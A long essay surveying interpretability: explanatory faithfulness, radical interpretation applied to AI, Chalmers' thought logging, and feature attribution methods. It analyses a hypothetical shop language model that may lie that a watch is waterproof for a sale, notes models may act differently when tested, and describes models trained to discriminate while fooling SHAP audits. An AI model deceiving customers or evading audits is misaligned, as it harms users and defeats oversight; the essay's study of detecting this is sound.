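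An explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. In practice, its intermediate values should closely match the network's activations at each layer. Behavioural faithfulness only requires the outputs to match. For inputs between 0 and 1, "peak" is behaviourally faithful to the small network, but it has no intermediate values to compare with h₁ and h₂. In the "excess" explanation, the sum matches h₁ and the excess matches h₂.

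Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations of neural networks that meet four conditions:

- **Model-level:** the explanation is about the neural network, not the larger system that may surround it, with its prompts, tools and rules for choosing words.
- **Ontic:** the explanation refers to real entities. "The aether pushed the bottle, which pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but it fails this condition if there is no aether.
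- **Causal-mechanistic:** the explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" only cites a law. A causal-mechanistic explanation is that heat made the rod's atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increased the average distance between them.
- **Falsifiable:** evidence could show that the explanation is wrong.

The definition excludes explanations based on a language model's written reasoning, because those concern the whole system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't think being excluded makes these explanations worthless.

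The second condition is hard to check. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the relevant variables in a network's computation are usually neither weights nor single units, and that researchers have to infer them, as physicists inferred subatomic particles. They defend belief in these variables with the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, which holds that it would be a miracle if scientific theories made so many successful new predictions while being far from the truth. They apply it first to networks, whose success on new inputs would be a miracle if their internal representations corresponded to nothing in the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations of networks, arguing that an explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation if it predicts the activations at every layer and interventions confirm that those activations are representations.

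But a network can predict its data well by learning patterns that are misleading outside that data. Lipton's pneumonia model, for example, learned to predict a lower risk of death for asthma patients. If a researcher's explanation predicts activations well, that is some evidence that it is roughly right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also infer that the ur-explanation is unique, but this doesn't follow, because a different explanation might predict the activations equally well.

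### What is left to disagree about

The two accounts overlap, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and goals. Someone who needs guarantees about a safety-critical system requires more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the choice of how to measure precision also depends on the interpreter's values. In the surrogate account's terms, the interpreter chooses D and decides how large an L is acceptable.

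Méloux and colleagues deny that a network has one correct explanation for all purposes. But they say that once researchers have fixed μ, E and D, finding the best explanation becomes an "objective inference problem" whose answer depends on the network.

Explanatory faithfulness can be written as one of these tasks. The answers to its questions are the activations at each layer, E contains algorithms with a stage for each layer, and D measures the distance between the predicted and actual activations. If both sides adopted this task, they should rank the candidates the same way. Both would also need to restrict E further, because a complete record of the network's calculation matches every activation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a record the "straightforward explanation" and say it is typically not a good one because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

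Researchers still disagree about whether that task has a special status. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it the goal of mechanistic interpretability, while Méloux and colleagues consider it one task among many and think the right one depends on what the researcher wants to know. For example, a hospital that only wants to predict when a network will make mistakes may do well with a surrogate that gets the network's intermediate steps wrong.

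The other concerns cases where two explanations fit all the evidence. A realist can maintain that one of them is true and that researchers haven't yet found out which. In an example from Joshi and colleagues that supports this, two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, are indistinguishable to someone who can only look at them, weigh them and pick them up, but a magnet reveals a difference that existed all along. They say that identifiability is about what someone can recover from the evidence, not about "what entities exist". Méloux and colleagues likewise say that their argument doesn't require anyone to give up realism, only that a realist who claims to have found a network's true algorithm must have evidence that rules out the alternatives.

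I find the realist response convincing when a further experiment could decide between the explanations, as the magnet does, but less so when none could. In the small network, h₂ can be described as detecting that both inputs are on or as correcting an overcount by h₁. Both descriptions imply the same activations and the same result for every intervention, so they are equally faithful by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own definition. If they are different explanations, the ur-explanation is not unique. A realist would do better to treat them as one explanation in two wordings, but then the choice between "detects" and "corrects" is up to the interpreter.

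Even if every network had a unique ur-explanation, people might not be able to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore propose a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its weak form, the conjecture is that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligence with implicit explanatory knowledge, within some limit on explanatory complexity. They leave that limit undefined and offer no argument for the conjecture, but they think mechanistic interpretability is intractable without something like it. On the surrogate account, much the same claim would be that some class of humanly understandable explanations has a low residual risk. Researchers could support this claim for a particular network by finding an explanation that answers the relevant questions well. Failing to find one would be weaker evidence against it, because they might have searched badly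 or chosen too narrow a class.

### Where the surrogate account does not apply

Méloux and colleagues exclude exploratory work from their account because its purpose is to generate hypotheses rather than test them. They also exclude systems that researchers cannot represent as a causal model with a fixed distribution of inputs. An AI agent may be hard to represent this way if its actions change its later inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account has a similar limit, since an explanation of a single network may reveal little about a system of interacting agents.

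The last exclusion is research on whether people can use an explanation, which studies what they understand rather than how closely the explanation matches the network. An engineer working alone can establish that "peak" has a lower expected error than "difference", but finding out whether an explanation of the mammogram network helps radiologists requires testing it with radiologists.

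## Interpretation as ascribing beliefs and goals

The explanations so far have described a network's calculations, or a simpler model of them. People usually explain one another's actions by beliefs and desires instead. For example, they say that someone took an umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes because they are attitudes to a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. In an older philosophical sense, interpreting a speaker means working out her attitudes and the meaning of her words from what she says and does. Some philosophers now want to interpret AI systems in this sense.

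### Translating an unknown language

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine imagines a translator who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. In his example, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. The speaker agrees when there is a rabbit and disagrees when there is an owl. But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, such as an ear still attached to it. The translation "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part" therefore passes every test as well.

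Quine argues that pointing to the ear and then the foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, would not settle whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or rabbit parts. The translator would first have to translate "is the same as". If the native expression means "is part of the same rabbit as", the speaker will say yes even if "gavagai" refers to rabbit parts.

Quine concludes that there is no fact about which translation is correct. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never completely settles any scientific theory, yet nobody infers from this that there are no facts about what those theories describe. Quine answered that rival translations remain open even after someone has settled on a complete theory of nature. His answer relies on his view that meaning depends only on how speakers are disposed to behave. Someone who could also inspect a speaker's internal workings might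 not accept that view.

### Belief and meaning as two unknowns

Donald Davidson, in his paper "Radical Interpretation" (1973), starts from a slightly richer kind of evidence, namely which sentences a speaker holds true and when. The difficulty is that this depends on two unknowns. A speaker holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what she believes. If the interpreter knew either one, he could work out the other, but at the start he knows neither. Davidson's method goes roughly as follows:

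1. Observe that the speaker holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near her.
2. Assume that she has noticed the rain and believes that it is raining. This is an application of the principle of charity, which tells the interpreter to make the speaker as intelligible as possible.
3. With the belief fixed, infer that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining.
4. Check this against other occasions and other sentences that contain the same words, and revise the assumed beliefs or meanings if she starts to look unintelligible.

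The method doesn't always lead to one answer. Suppose someone calls emeralds "blue". An interpreter can say that she means green by "blue" and correctly believes that emeralds are green, or that she means blue and wrongly believes that emeralds are blue. Seeing whether she groups emeralds with grass or with sapphires would help, but an interpreter can usually keep the account this evidence counts against by changing something else, such as his view of what she thinks she is sorting. Davidson thought that nothing in the world decides between the two accounts. Unlike Quine, he did not infer that there are no facts about meaning. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers.

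The comparison works better for Quine's rabbits than for the emeralds. A temperature in Fahrenheit never contradicts the same temperature in centigrade, but the emerald speaker's statement is true under one interpretation and false under the other.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives the interpreter much more information. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the state of his brain, and have to "solve for the rest": what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis is asking how the physical facts determine these other facts, not proposing a practical method for discovering them.

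He proposes six constraints on a solution. Karl should believe and desire what he ought to, given his evidence and training, and his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Karl should normally try to speak truthfully, and his beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has a special reason for deception or secrecy. The rules of his language should be finite and preferably simple. Finally, his attitudes should be the same whether stated in his language or in ours.

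Lewis thinks Davidson's approach relies too heavily on language. He would first work out Karl's beliefs and desires from everything Karl does, treating speech as one kind of behaviour, and then work out what Karl's words mean. This order is harder to follow with a chatbot, because nearly everything it does is speech.

Lewis accepts some indeterminacy. If no interpretation satisfies every constraint perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he denies that two quite different sets of beliefs and desires could both satisfy the constraints perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that "we have not yet found all the constraints". He calls this a credo, and his only argument for it is the lack of convincing counterexamples.

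Daniel Dennett is more willing to accept rival interpretations. His "intentional stance" is the strategy of treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. A person playing against a chess program does this when she expects it to protect its queen. Dennett thinks having beliefs is little more than being predictable by this strategy, so if two sets of beliefs predict a system's behaviour equally well, there need not be a deeper fact that favours one of them.

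### A log of what a system believes and wants

Nobody knows every physical fact about a person, as Lewis's interpreter is supposed to, but developers come close with a neural network because they have all its weights and activations. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes starting from these computational facts, adding relevant facts about the system's environment, and inferring the system's attitudes from both.

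Chalmers calls this propositional interpretability, and its central challenge is "thought logging", which means listing a system's attitudes as they change over time. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning, a judgement with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the new goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log may be impossible, since a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. He suggests restricting the log to attitudes that are active at the time, or to the most significant ones. Ideally, the log would also show which attitudes led to which others and what mechanisms produced them.

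A log of active concepts would not show how the system combines them. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even the whole proposition would not show whether the system believes it or has it as a goal. A system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or may have the goal of causing one, and anyone responsible for its safety needs to know which.

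Chalmers does not assume that AI systems have minds. He allows for "generalised" attitudes that require much less. In this sense, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70.

He considers four existing methods that might contribute to a log:

- **Causal tracing** is a form of activation patching. Meng and colleagues used it to find which layers of a language model mattered most when it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They could then edit an important middle layer so that the model said "Rome" and even advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the edited model did not answer "the Eiffel Tower" when asked about a tower in Rome, which is odd if the edit had changed a belief about where the tower is.
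- **Probes** can test for whole propositions. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read off, for example, whether there was a black tile on e4. When they changed the activations to indicate a white tile, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. However, each probe tests for a proposition that someone has thought of in advance, and training it requires knowing when that proposition is true. It is also unclear how to train probes for goals without independent information about what the goals are.
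- **Sparse autoencoders** don't need a list of propositions in advance. One study of a Claude model used an autoencoder with 34 million units, of which about 100 were active at a time. But most of the units that people could label seemed to stand for concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A unit labelled "sycophancy" is ambiguous, since a model can flatter someone without having the concept of flattery.
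- **Chains of thought**, the reasoning that some language models write out before answering, already consist of sentences and may mention goals and probabilities. They would make a convenient log if they were accurate, but they are often unfaithful and leave things out.

Chalmers cites work by Feng and colleagues as a way to get from concepts to propositions. They trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to detect which name goes with which country. Combining the probes' outputs could then give the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. This is still far from a general thought log, and Chalmers expects the research to take decades.

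### The objection that probes are too coarse

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that methods of this kind can identify beliefs and goals without much more evidence about behaviour. They begin with four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein set for an internal state to count as a belief. Such states should generally be true where we would expect the system to be right (accuracy), fit together logically (coherence), work the same way across topics (uniformity), and guide what the system does (use).

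Friedman and Duede review mixed evidence on whether language models represent truth. An early probe for truth, trained on affirmative statements, failed on sentences containing "not", so it had not found a general representation of truth. Marks and Tegmark later found a direction in the activations of large models that separated true from false statements across several datasets, and they could intervene to make a model treat a false statement as true. Other researchers argue that models have two such directions, one general and one that depends on whether the sentence is negated. It is unclear how much these representations affect what models output.

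Friedman and Duede's main objection is that a state could meet all four conditions and still be acceptance rather than belief. To accept a proposition, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept during a trial that her client is innocent. Like belief, acceptance can guide behaviour, extend over many subjects and be fairly coherent. But acceptance changes with the practical stakes, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts. A probe trained on sentences labelled "true" and "false" is too coarse to distinguish the two. It may not even be detecting truth, because the labels would be nearly the same if they marked what experts widely believe.

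Friedman and Duede therefore recommend studying behaviour across many settings, varying the model's training and instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use and the conversation so far. They want "severe" tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. In their analogy, someone who studied a single ostrich feather would be unlikely to discover flight, but someone who has watched birds fly knows what to look for in a feather.

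Friedman and Duede give the example of a study by Geng and colleagues, who asked language models questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, then tested whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. When the researchers repeated the test after the models had debated the issue or read about it, both the stated views and the choices had shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that this result is useful whether or not the models have beliefs. They would largely set that question aside and ask what a model does and when, although they still see some value in methods that examine a model's internals.

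This is a good objection to probes used alone, but it doesn't rule out using them in better experiments. Researchers could run the same probe while changing the stakes and the evidence separately. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that purely behavioural tests also have a weakness, because a model may act differently when it detects a test. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects a sharp choice between studying a model's internals and studying its behaviour. Researchers already judge interventions on internals by their effects on behaviour, and careful study of behaviour can suggest which mechanisms to look for.

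### A false answer from a shop's language model

Suppose a language model working as a shop's sales assistant tells a customer that a watch is waterproof. The watch withstands rain but leaks when someone swims with it. The model may believe what it said, have no settled belief about the watch, or believe that the watch leaks and say otherwise.

Lewis's constraints suggest why an interpreter can't decide this from the answer alone. The interpreter has to find beliefs and desires that together make the answer reasonable. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the watch being waterproof, and values a true answer at 1 and a false answer at 0. The expected value of "yes" is 0.9, and that of "no" is 0.1. Now suppose the probability is 0.1 and the model also values a sale at 2, where "yes" leads to a sale and "no" does not. The expected value of "yes" is 0.1 + 2 = 2.1, and that of "no"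 is 0.9. "Yes" has the higher expected value in both cases, although the beliefs are nearly opposite.

Removing the value of the sale separates these two cases. The model with the false belief should still say "yes", but the other should now say "no", which has an expected value of 0.9, against 0.1 for "yes". Rephrasing the question is another useful test. According to Chalmers, a wrong answer that stays the same suggests a false belief, while answers that change with the prompt suggest no stable belief. As with the emeralds, the model may also mean something different by the word, using "waterproof" for anything that withstands rain.

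| Interpretation | "Can I swim with it?", asked by a customer in various ways | "Is it waterproof?", with no sale at stake | Choosing a watch for a diver, with no sale at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the watch is waterproof | Yes | Yes | May choose this watch |
| Has no settled belief | Answers vary | Answers vary | Choices vary |
| Believes the watch leaks but wants the sale | Yes | No | Chooses another watch |
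| Means "rainproof" by "waterproof" | No | Yes | Chooses another watch |

These tests need controls because taking the sale out of the instructions also changes their wording, and a model with no settled belief might change its answer for that reason alone. Researchers should compare the result with the effect of equally large wording changes that keep the incentive. They should also ask each question in a new conversation, because Geng and colleagues found that earlier exchanges can shift a model's answers.

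If the results match the third row, three interpretations fit. A natural one is that the model lied to the customer. But the model may merely accept the shop's claim while it is selling, as the lawyer accepts her client's innocence. Or its beliefs may be fragmented, so that it believes the watch is waterproof when acting as a salesperson and believes the watch leaks when asked in another setting. Only the lie requires the model to represent the watch as leaking while telling the customer otherwise, and correct answers in other conversations don't show that it does.

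Evidence from inside the model could help. Researchers might train a probe on true and false statements about other products, check that it also works on negated sentences and unfamiliar subjects, and apply it while the model answers the customer. If the probe indicated that the watch leaks, and changing the activations it reads also changed whether the model steered the conversation away from swimming, the case for a lie would be much stronger. It would still not be conclusive, because the probe might be detecting what the manual says about the watch. Williams and colleagues say it is an open question in the field whether current models have the states needed to lie at all.

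### Whether people are any easier to interpret

This kind of interpretation typically fails when someone ascribes a familiar human state although the evidence fits other states equally well. One example would be calling the watch answer a lie based on the behavioural tests. People can just as easily be too quick to deny that a model has such a state. In work that Friedman and Duede discuss, Iwan Williams asks whether language models have intentions. A model writing a rhyming couplet may settle on "hat" as the last word, while the unchosen "cat" still influences how it writes the line. Williams takes this as a sign that the model lacks the commitment of a human intention. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a plan B in mind and let it affect how they carry out plan A.

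A defender can say that Quine's and Davidson's examples were about human speakers, who also give wrong answers, contradict themselves and change their minds when someone rephrases a question. Chalmers notes that nobody concludes from this that people have no beliefs. He suggests treating a model's unstable answers like cases of what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", where a person neither clearly believes something nor clearly lacks the belief.

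The reply is right that uncertainty about an attitude doesn't show that there is none, but interpreters have more evidence to use with people than with language models. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, argues that what a state means depends on its usual role in things of the same kind. If a state of a mass-produced calculator normally stores a particular number, then a defective calculator in that state has stored the number too, even if the state no longer has its normal effects. Similarly, we can use what we know about other people to interpret one person's unusual behaviour. It isn't obvious what kind a language model belongs to. The kind might include every model with the same architecture, or only the same trained network in other conversations, and these choices could lead to different interpretations. Lewis accepts that an unclear choice of kind is a source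 of indeterminacy.

His principle of charity also assumes that Karl learns from evidence in roughly the way we do and shares roughly our basic values. He considers it well confirmed that some set of beliefs and desires will fit a human. Nobody has comparable evidence about language models, whose training gives them a different history and perhaps different goals. If a human salesperson tells a customer that a leaking watch is waterproof and admits the truth to a friend, the customer has good reason to call the claim a lie, because she knows a great deal about how salespeople think. The same two statements from a language model are weaker evidence of a lie.

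## What it means for an input to be important

We can explain why the shop's model called the watch waterproof by looking at its input instead of its beliefs. One sentence in the shop's instructions may have led to the answer, and the customer's wording may have made no difference. Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it mattered, but "mattered" has several exact meanings, and methods that use different ones often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two methods' scores for the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

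### Slopes and removals

The gradient of a network's output with respect to an input measures how fast the output changes when that input changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. Gradient saliency uses this gradient as the input's score, sometimes ignoring its sign. For an image, the scores of all the pixels form a saliency map.

A removal-based score is the change in the network's output when another value, called the baseline, replaces the input. Occlusion, for example, covers one patch of an image at a time and records how much the output changes.

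Suppose a model outputs min(x, 1), which equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, because changing x slightly doesn't change the output. The removal score is 1, because setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Which score is right depends on whether the question is about changing x slightly or removing it. A gradient of 0 is misleading only if the question is about removal, although researchers often list such flat regions, which they call saturation, as a weakness of gradients.

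The removal score depends on the baseline, just as the effect of ablating a unit depends on the replacement value. If x is changed from 2 to 1.5 instead of to 0, the score is 0. With a black baseline, every black pixel in an image scores 0, even if the network recognises an object by its dark colour.

Integrated Gradients is a popular method that combines the two ideas. It moves from the baseline to the actual input in small steps, multiplies the slope by the size of each step, and adds up the results. For min(x, 1), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the total is 1. The total always equals the removal score when there is only one input, but with several inputs the method has to divide the credit among them, and the division depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies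 x₁ by x₂, with both inputs equal to 1. If the baseline is 0 for both, each input gets ½. If the baseline is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, only x₂ changes along the path, so it gets all the credit.

### Shapley values and an input with a copy

Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory about how to divide a team's earnings among its members. To apply them to a network, researchers start with every input missing and add the inputs one at a time, measuring how much each addition changes the expected output. An input's Shapley value is the average change from adding it, taken over all possible orders.

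Lloyd Shapley proved that only this division meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, players who contribute equally get equal shares, a player who never contributes anything gets 0, and a player's share in two games combined is the sum of the shares in each. An exact calculation has to consider every subset of the inputs, and 20 inputs have more than a million subsets. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, therefore often approximates the values.

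Shapley's conditions don't define what it means for an input to be missing, so researchers have to choose where its replacement value comes from. They can draw it from all the data, which ignores any correlation between the missing input and the inputs that are present. They can also draw it only from cases that match the inputs that are present, which preserves those correlations.

Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. In the data, x₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x₂ always equals x₁. How important is each input when both are 1?

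| Inputs present | Expected output if inputs vary independently | Expected output if correlations are kept |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only in the third row. If the inputs vary independently, knowing that x₂ is 1 leaves x₁ equally likely to be 0 or 1, but if we keep the correlations, x₁ must also be 1.

If the inputs vary independently, adding x₁ raises the expected output by 0.5 whether it comes before or after x₂, and adding x₂ never changes it, so the Shapley values are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. If the correlations are kept, whichever input comes first raises the expected output by 0.5, and the other adds nothing. Each input comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.25. In both cases the values add up to 0.5, which is the actual output (1) minus the average output (0.5).

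Deciding to keep the correlations still doesn't determine the scores. Suppose we remove only x₁ and fill it in from cases with the same x₂. Since x₂ is 1, the replacement for x₁ is also 1 and the output stays the same. Removing only x₂ has no effect either, so both inputs score 0. These scores make sense as a measure of what each input adds once the other is known, but a reader who saw only the scores might conclude that the model ignores its inputs.

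### Fidelity to the model and fidelity to the world

Statisticians disagree about how to handle missing inputs. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues recommend varying inputs independently for almost every purpose, while Aas and colleagues prefer to keep the correlations between them because independent variation tests the model on combinations that never occur.

The philosopher David Watson thinks the two sides are answering different questions. Varying inputs independently gives scores that are faithful to the model, because they reflect what the model would output if its inputs changed. Keeping the correlations is a way to be faithful to the world, or at least to the process that generated the data. In his example, a network diagnoses a patient called Jack with a rare disease although he has no symptoms. Jack may want to know what in his medical record led to the diagnosis,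 perhaps because he suspects that the network discriminates against him. Or he may trust the network and want to know what in his body accounts for the disease. If his heart rate merely accompanies the biological cause, it could explain the diagnosis without explaining the disease.

In the copied-input example, x₁ and x₂ could be two laboratories' results for the same blood marker. The scores of 0.5 and 0 are faithful to the model, which never uses the second laboratory's result. The scores of 0.25 and 0.25 are faithful to the data, in which the two results carry the same information.

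Watson's distinction explains why both pairs of scores can be correct, but keeping the correlations is not enough to find causes. The scores would be 0.25 and 0.25 whether x₁ caused the disease, x₂ did, or neither did. Watson accepts that someone who wants to learn about causes in the world also needs a causal model.

His advice to use independent variation when auditing a model also needs care. Suppose x₁ is a loan applicant's neighbourhood, x₂ is her ethnicity, and the two coincide perfectly. Ethnicity gets a score of 0, which is correct because the model never uses it, yet every approval goes to members of one ethnic group. An auditor who wants to know the effects of the decisions should compare approval rates between groups, which requires no attribution.

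Varying the inputs independently can also produce scores that have little to do with any real case. A second model that outputs x₁ + 5(x₁ − x₂) is identical to the first on the data, where x₁ − x₂ is always 0. But it outputs 6 for inputs of 1 and 0, and −5 for 0 and 1, which never occur in the data. When both inputs are 1, varying them independently gives Shapley values of 3 and −2.5, compared with 0.5 and 0 for the first model. If the correlations are kept, the scores are 0.25 and 0.25 for both models. The models do differ, but the difference matters only if the inputs may someday stop matching.

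Someone can exploit this gap deliberately. Sarpong and Commey describe how Slack and colleagues showed that a model can be trained to discriminate on real cases but behave acceptably on the unrealistic inputs that SHAP and LIME use. (LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input.) The scores for such a model look harmless even though its decisions are discriminatory.

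Copied inputs cause a further problem when researchers retrain a model. Training on the data above could produce a model that uses x₁, one that uses x₂, or one that uses their average, and all three would predict equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. A ranking that is faithful to each model may reverse after retraining, while one that stays the same must either be wrong about some of the models or leave the two inputs tied, which makes it incomplete.

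### A test with random weights

Researchers used to judge saliency maps largely by eye. A map that highlighted the bird in a photograph of a bird seemed a good explanation of the label "bird". In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depended on what the network had learned.

In one experiment, the researchers replaced a network's weights with random values, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back until they had replaced all the learned weights. This took 17 stages with Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs. They also randomised one layer at a time, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In another experiment, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them,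 though these networks did no better than chance on new images. In each case, they compared the resulting maps with those from the properly trained network, using rank correlations and measures of visual similarity.

Gradient maps changed substantially in both experiments, as did maps from GradCAM, which highlights broad regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. It failed because its maps hardly changed, even when all the weights were random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM's map by Guided Backpropagation's, also failed.

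The results for Integrated Gradients and for gradient × input (the slope multiplied by the input's value) were mixed. A bird's outline remained visible after several stages of randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost immediately. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input, or by its difference from the baseline. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so only the digit can get non-zero scores, whatever the weights are. Sarpong and Commey's tables list both methods as passing. That is fair for the signed scores, but someone who looked only at the map's brightness could mistake a random network for a trained one.

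Adebayo and colleagues also found that some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) points out that edges attract people's attention anyway, so a map of edges will tend to look sensible.

A map that stays the same when the weights are random can't help anyone find an error in the weights. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, since a map can change with the weights and still mislead. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method fails can depend on the images. Guided Backpropagation also passed on tasks in which each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. In an ordinary photograph of a bird, the bird is both the most conspicuous object and the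 one the network should use, so it is hard to tell whether a map that highlights the bird reflects the image or the network.

### Equal scores for opposite behaviour

Even a method that depends on the network may not answer the question people use it for. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for complete and linear methods, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score its function would get alone.

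With a single input, completeness fixes the score. Take three models at x = 2, with a baseline of 0:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | If x rises slightly above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output stays the same |
| max(0, x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| min(x, 3 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

The scores are identical although the models behave differently near x = 2. Conversely, a model that always outputs 1 behaves exactly like min(x, 1) there, but its score is 0.

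The nine-number network is another example. It outputs 0 both when its inputs are 1 and 1 and when they are 0 and 0. With 0 and 0 as the baseline, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give both inputs a score of 0, since the scores must add up to 0 and the inputs are interchangeable. Yet changing either input alone from 1 to 0 raises the output to 1, so a score of 0 does not establish that an input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a clinical study in which researchers took Shapley values close to 0 to mean that certain eligibility rules for a trial had no effect on the results for patient survival.

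The theorem has two main assumptions besides completeness and linearity. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood of x that the question is about, and the class of models must be rich enough to combine the behaviours in question near x with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can usually do this.

Now suppose someone uses an input's score to decide whether the output rises or falls as that input increases. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all the falling models, that she correctly says "falling", and let specificity be the lowest probability, over all the rising models, that she correctly says "rising". The theorem is that

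sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on the score alone is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof works as follows:

1. Choose any score and any behaviour near x. By adjusting a model far from x, it is possible to build one that has both.
2. So there is a rising model and a falling model with the same score.
3. A rule that uses only the score must treat them alike. If it says "falling" with probability t, it is right about the falling model with probability t and right about the rising model with probability 1 − t.
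4. Sensitivity is therefore at most t and specificity at most 1 − t, so they add up to at most 1.

The theorem covers the worst case, so the methods might work better on the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, with ten networks per dataset. They shifted single features by up to 10% of their range and compared the effect on the output with what the scores suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at identifying which features made a substantial difference. On simple tabular data, gradients and other local methods could do better. On images, every method did about as badly as guessing, although single pixels are a harsh test because few people want to know what one pixel does.

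The theorem rules out less than Sarpong and Commey's summary suggests, which is that no attribution method can have a short list of intuitive properties at once. Complete and linear scores still correctly describe how the output differs from the baseline, and they identify the behaviour of linear models. Gradients are reliable for small enough changes. A researcher who knows more about how a network was trained may also be able to exclude the models that cause the problem. Anyone who can run the network can change the input and see how the output changes.

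### Whether it helps to state the choice

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on choices its users rarely see, and that many well-known failures come from leaving them unstated. They organise the methods around five choices: how to define a missing input, which baseline to use, which path to follow from the baseline to the input, how to generate altered inputs, and how to pass credit back through the layers.

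| Failure | Choice behind it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An input that matters gets a score near 0 | Using the slope at a single point | Add up slopes along a path |
| A different baseline gives different scores | The baseline | Report it, or average over several |
| Scores depend on impossible inputs | How to replace missing inputs | Draw realistic replacements |
| A map survives random weights | The rule for passing credit back | Report a randomisation test |
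| Two methods disagree | Any of the five | Compare them with the same choices |

On this view, the scores' dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers don't say which baseline they used, or if they present the scores as the only correct ones. Similarly, a disagreement between two methods reveals something about the network only if researchers made the same choices for both.

Reporting how a score was calculated removes some problems completely. For the model that multiplies its inputs, scores of ½ and ½ no longer conflict with scores of 0 and 1 once each pair is reported with its baseline. Other problems remain. Guided Backpropagation's maps still don't depend on the weights, even when we accurately describe how the method discards negative values. And if someone has trained a model to behave well on exactly the inputs that SHAP uses, readers can't learn this from being told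 which inputs those are.

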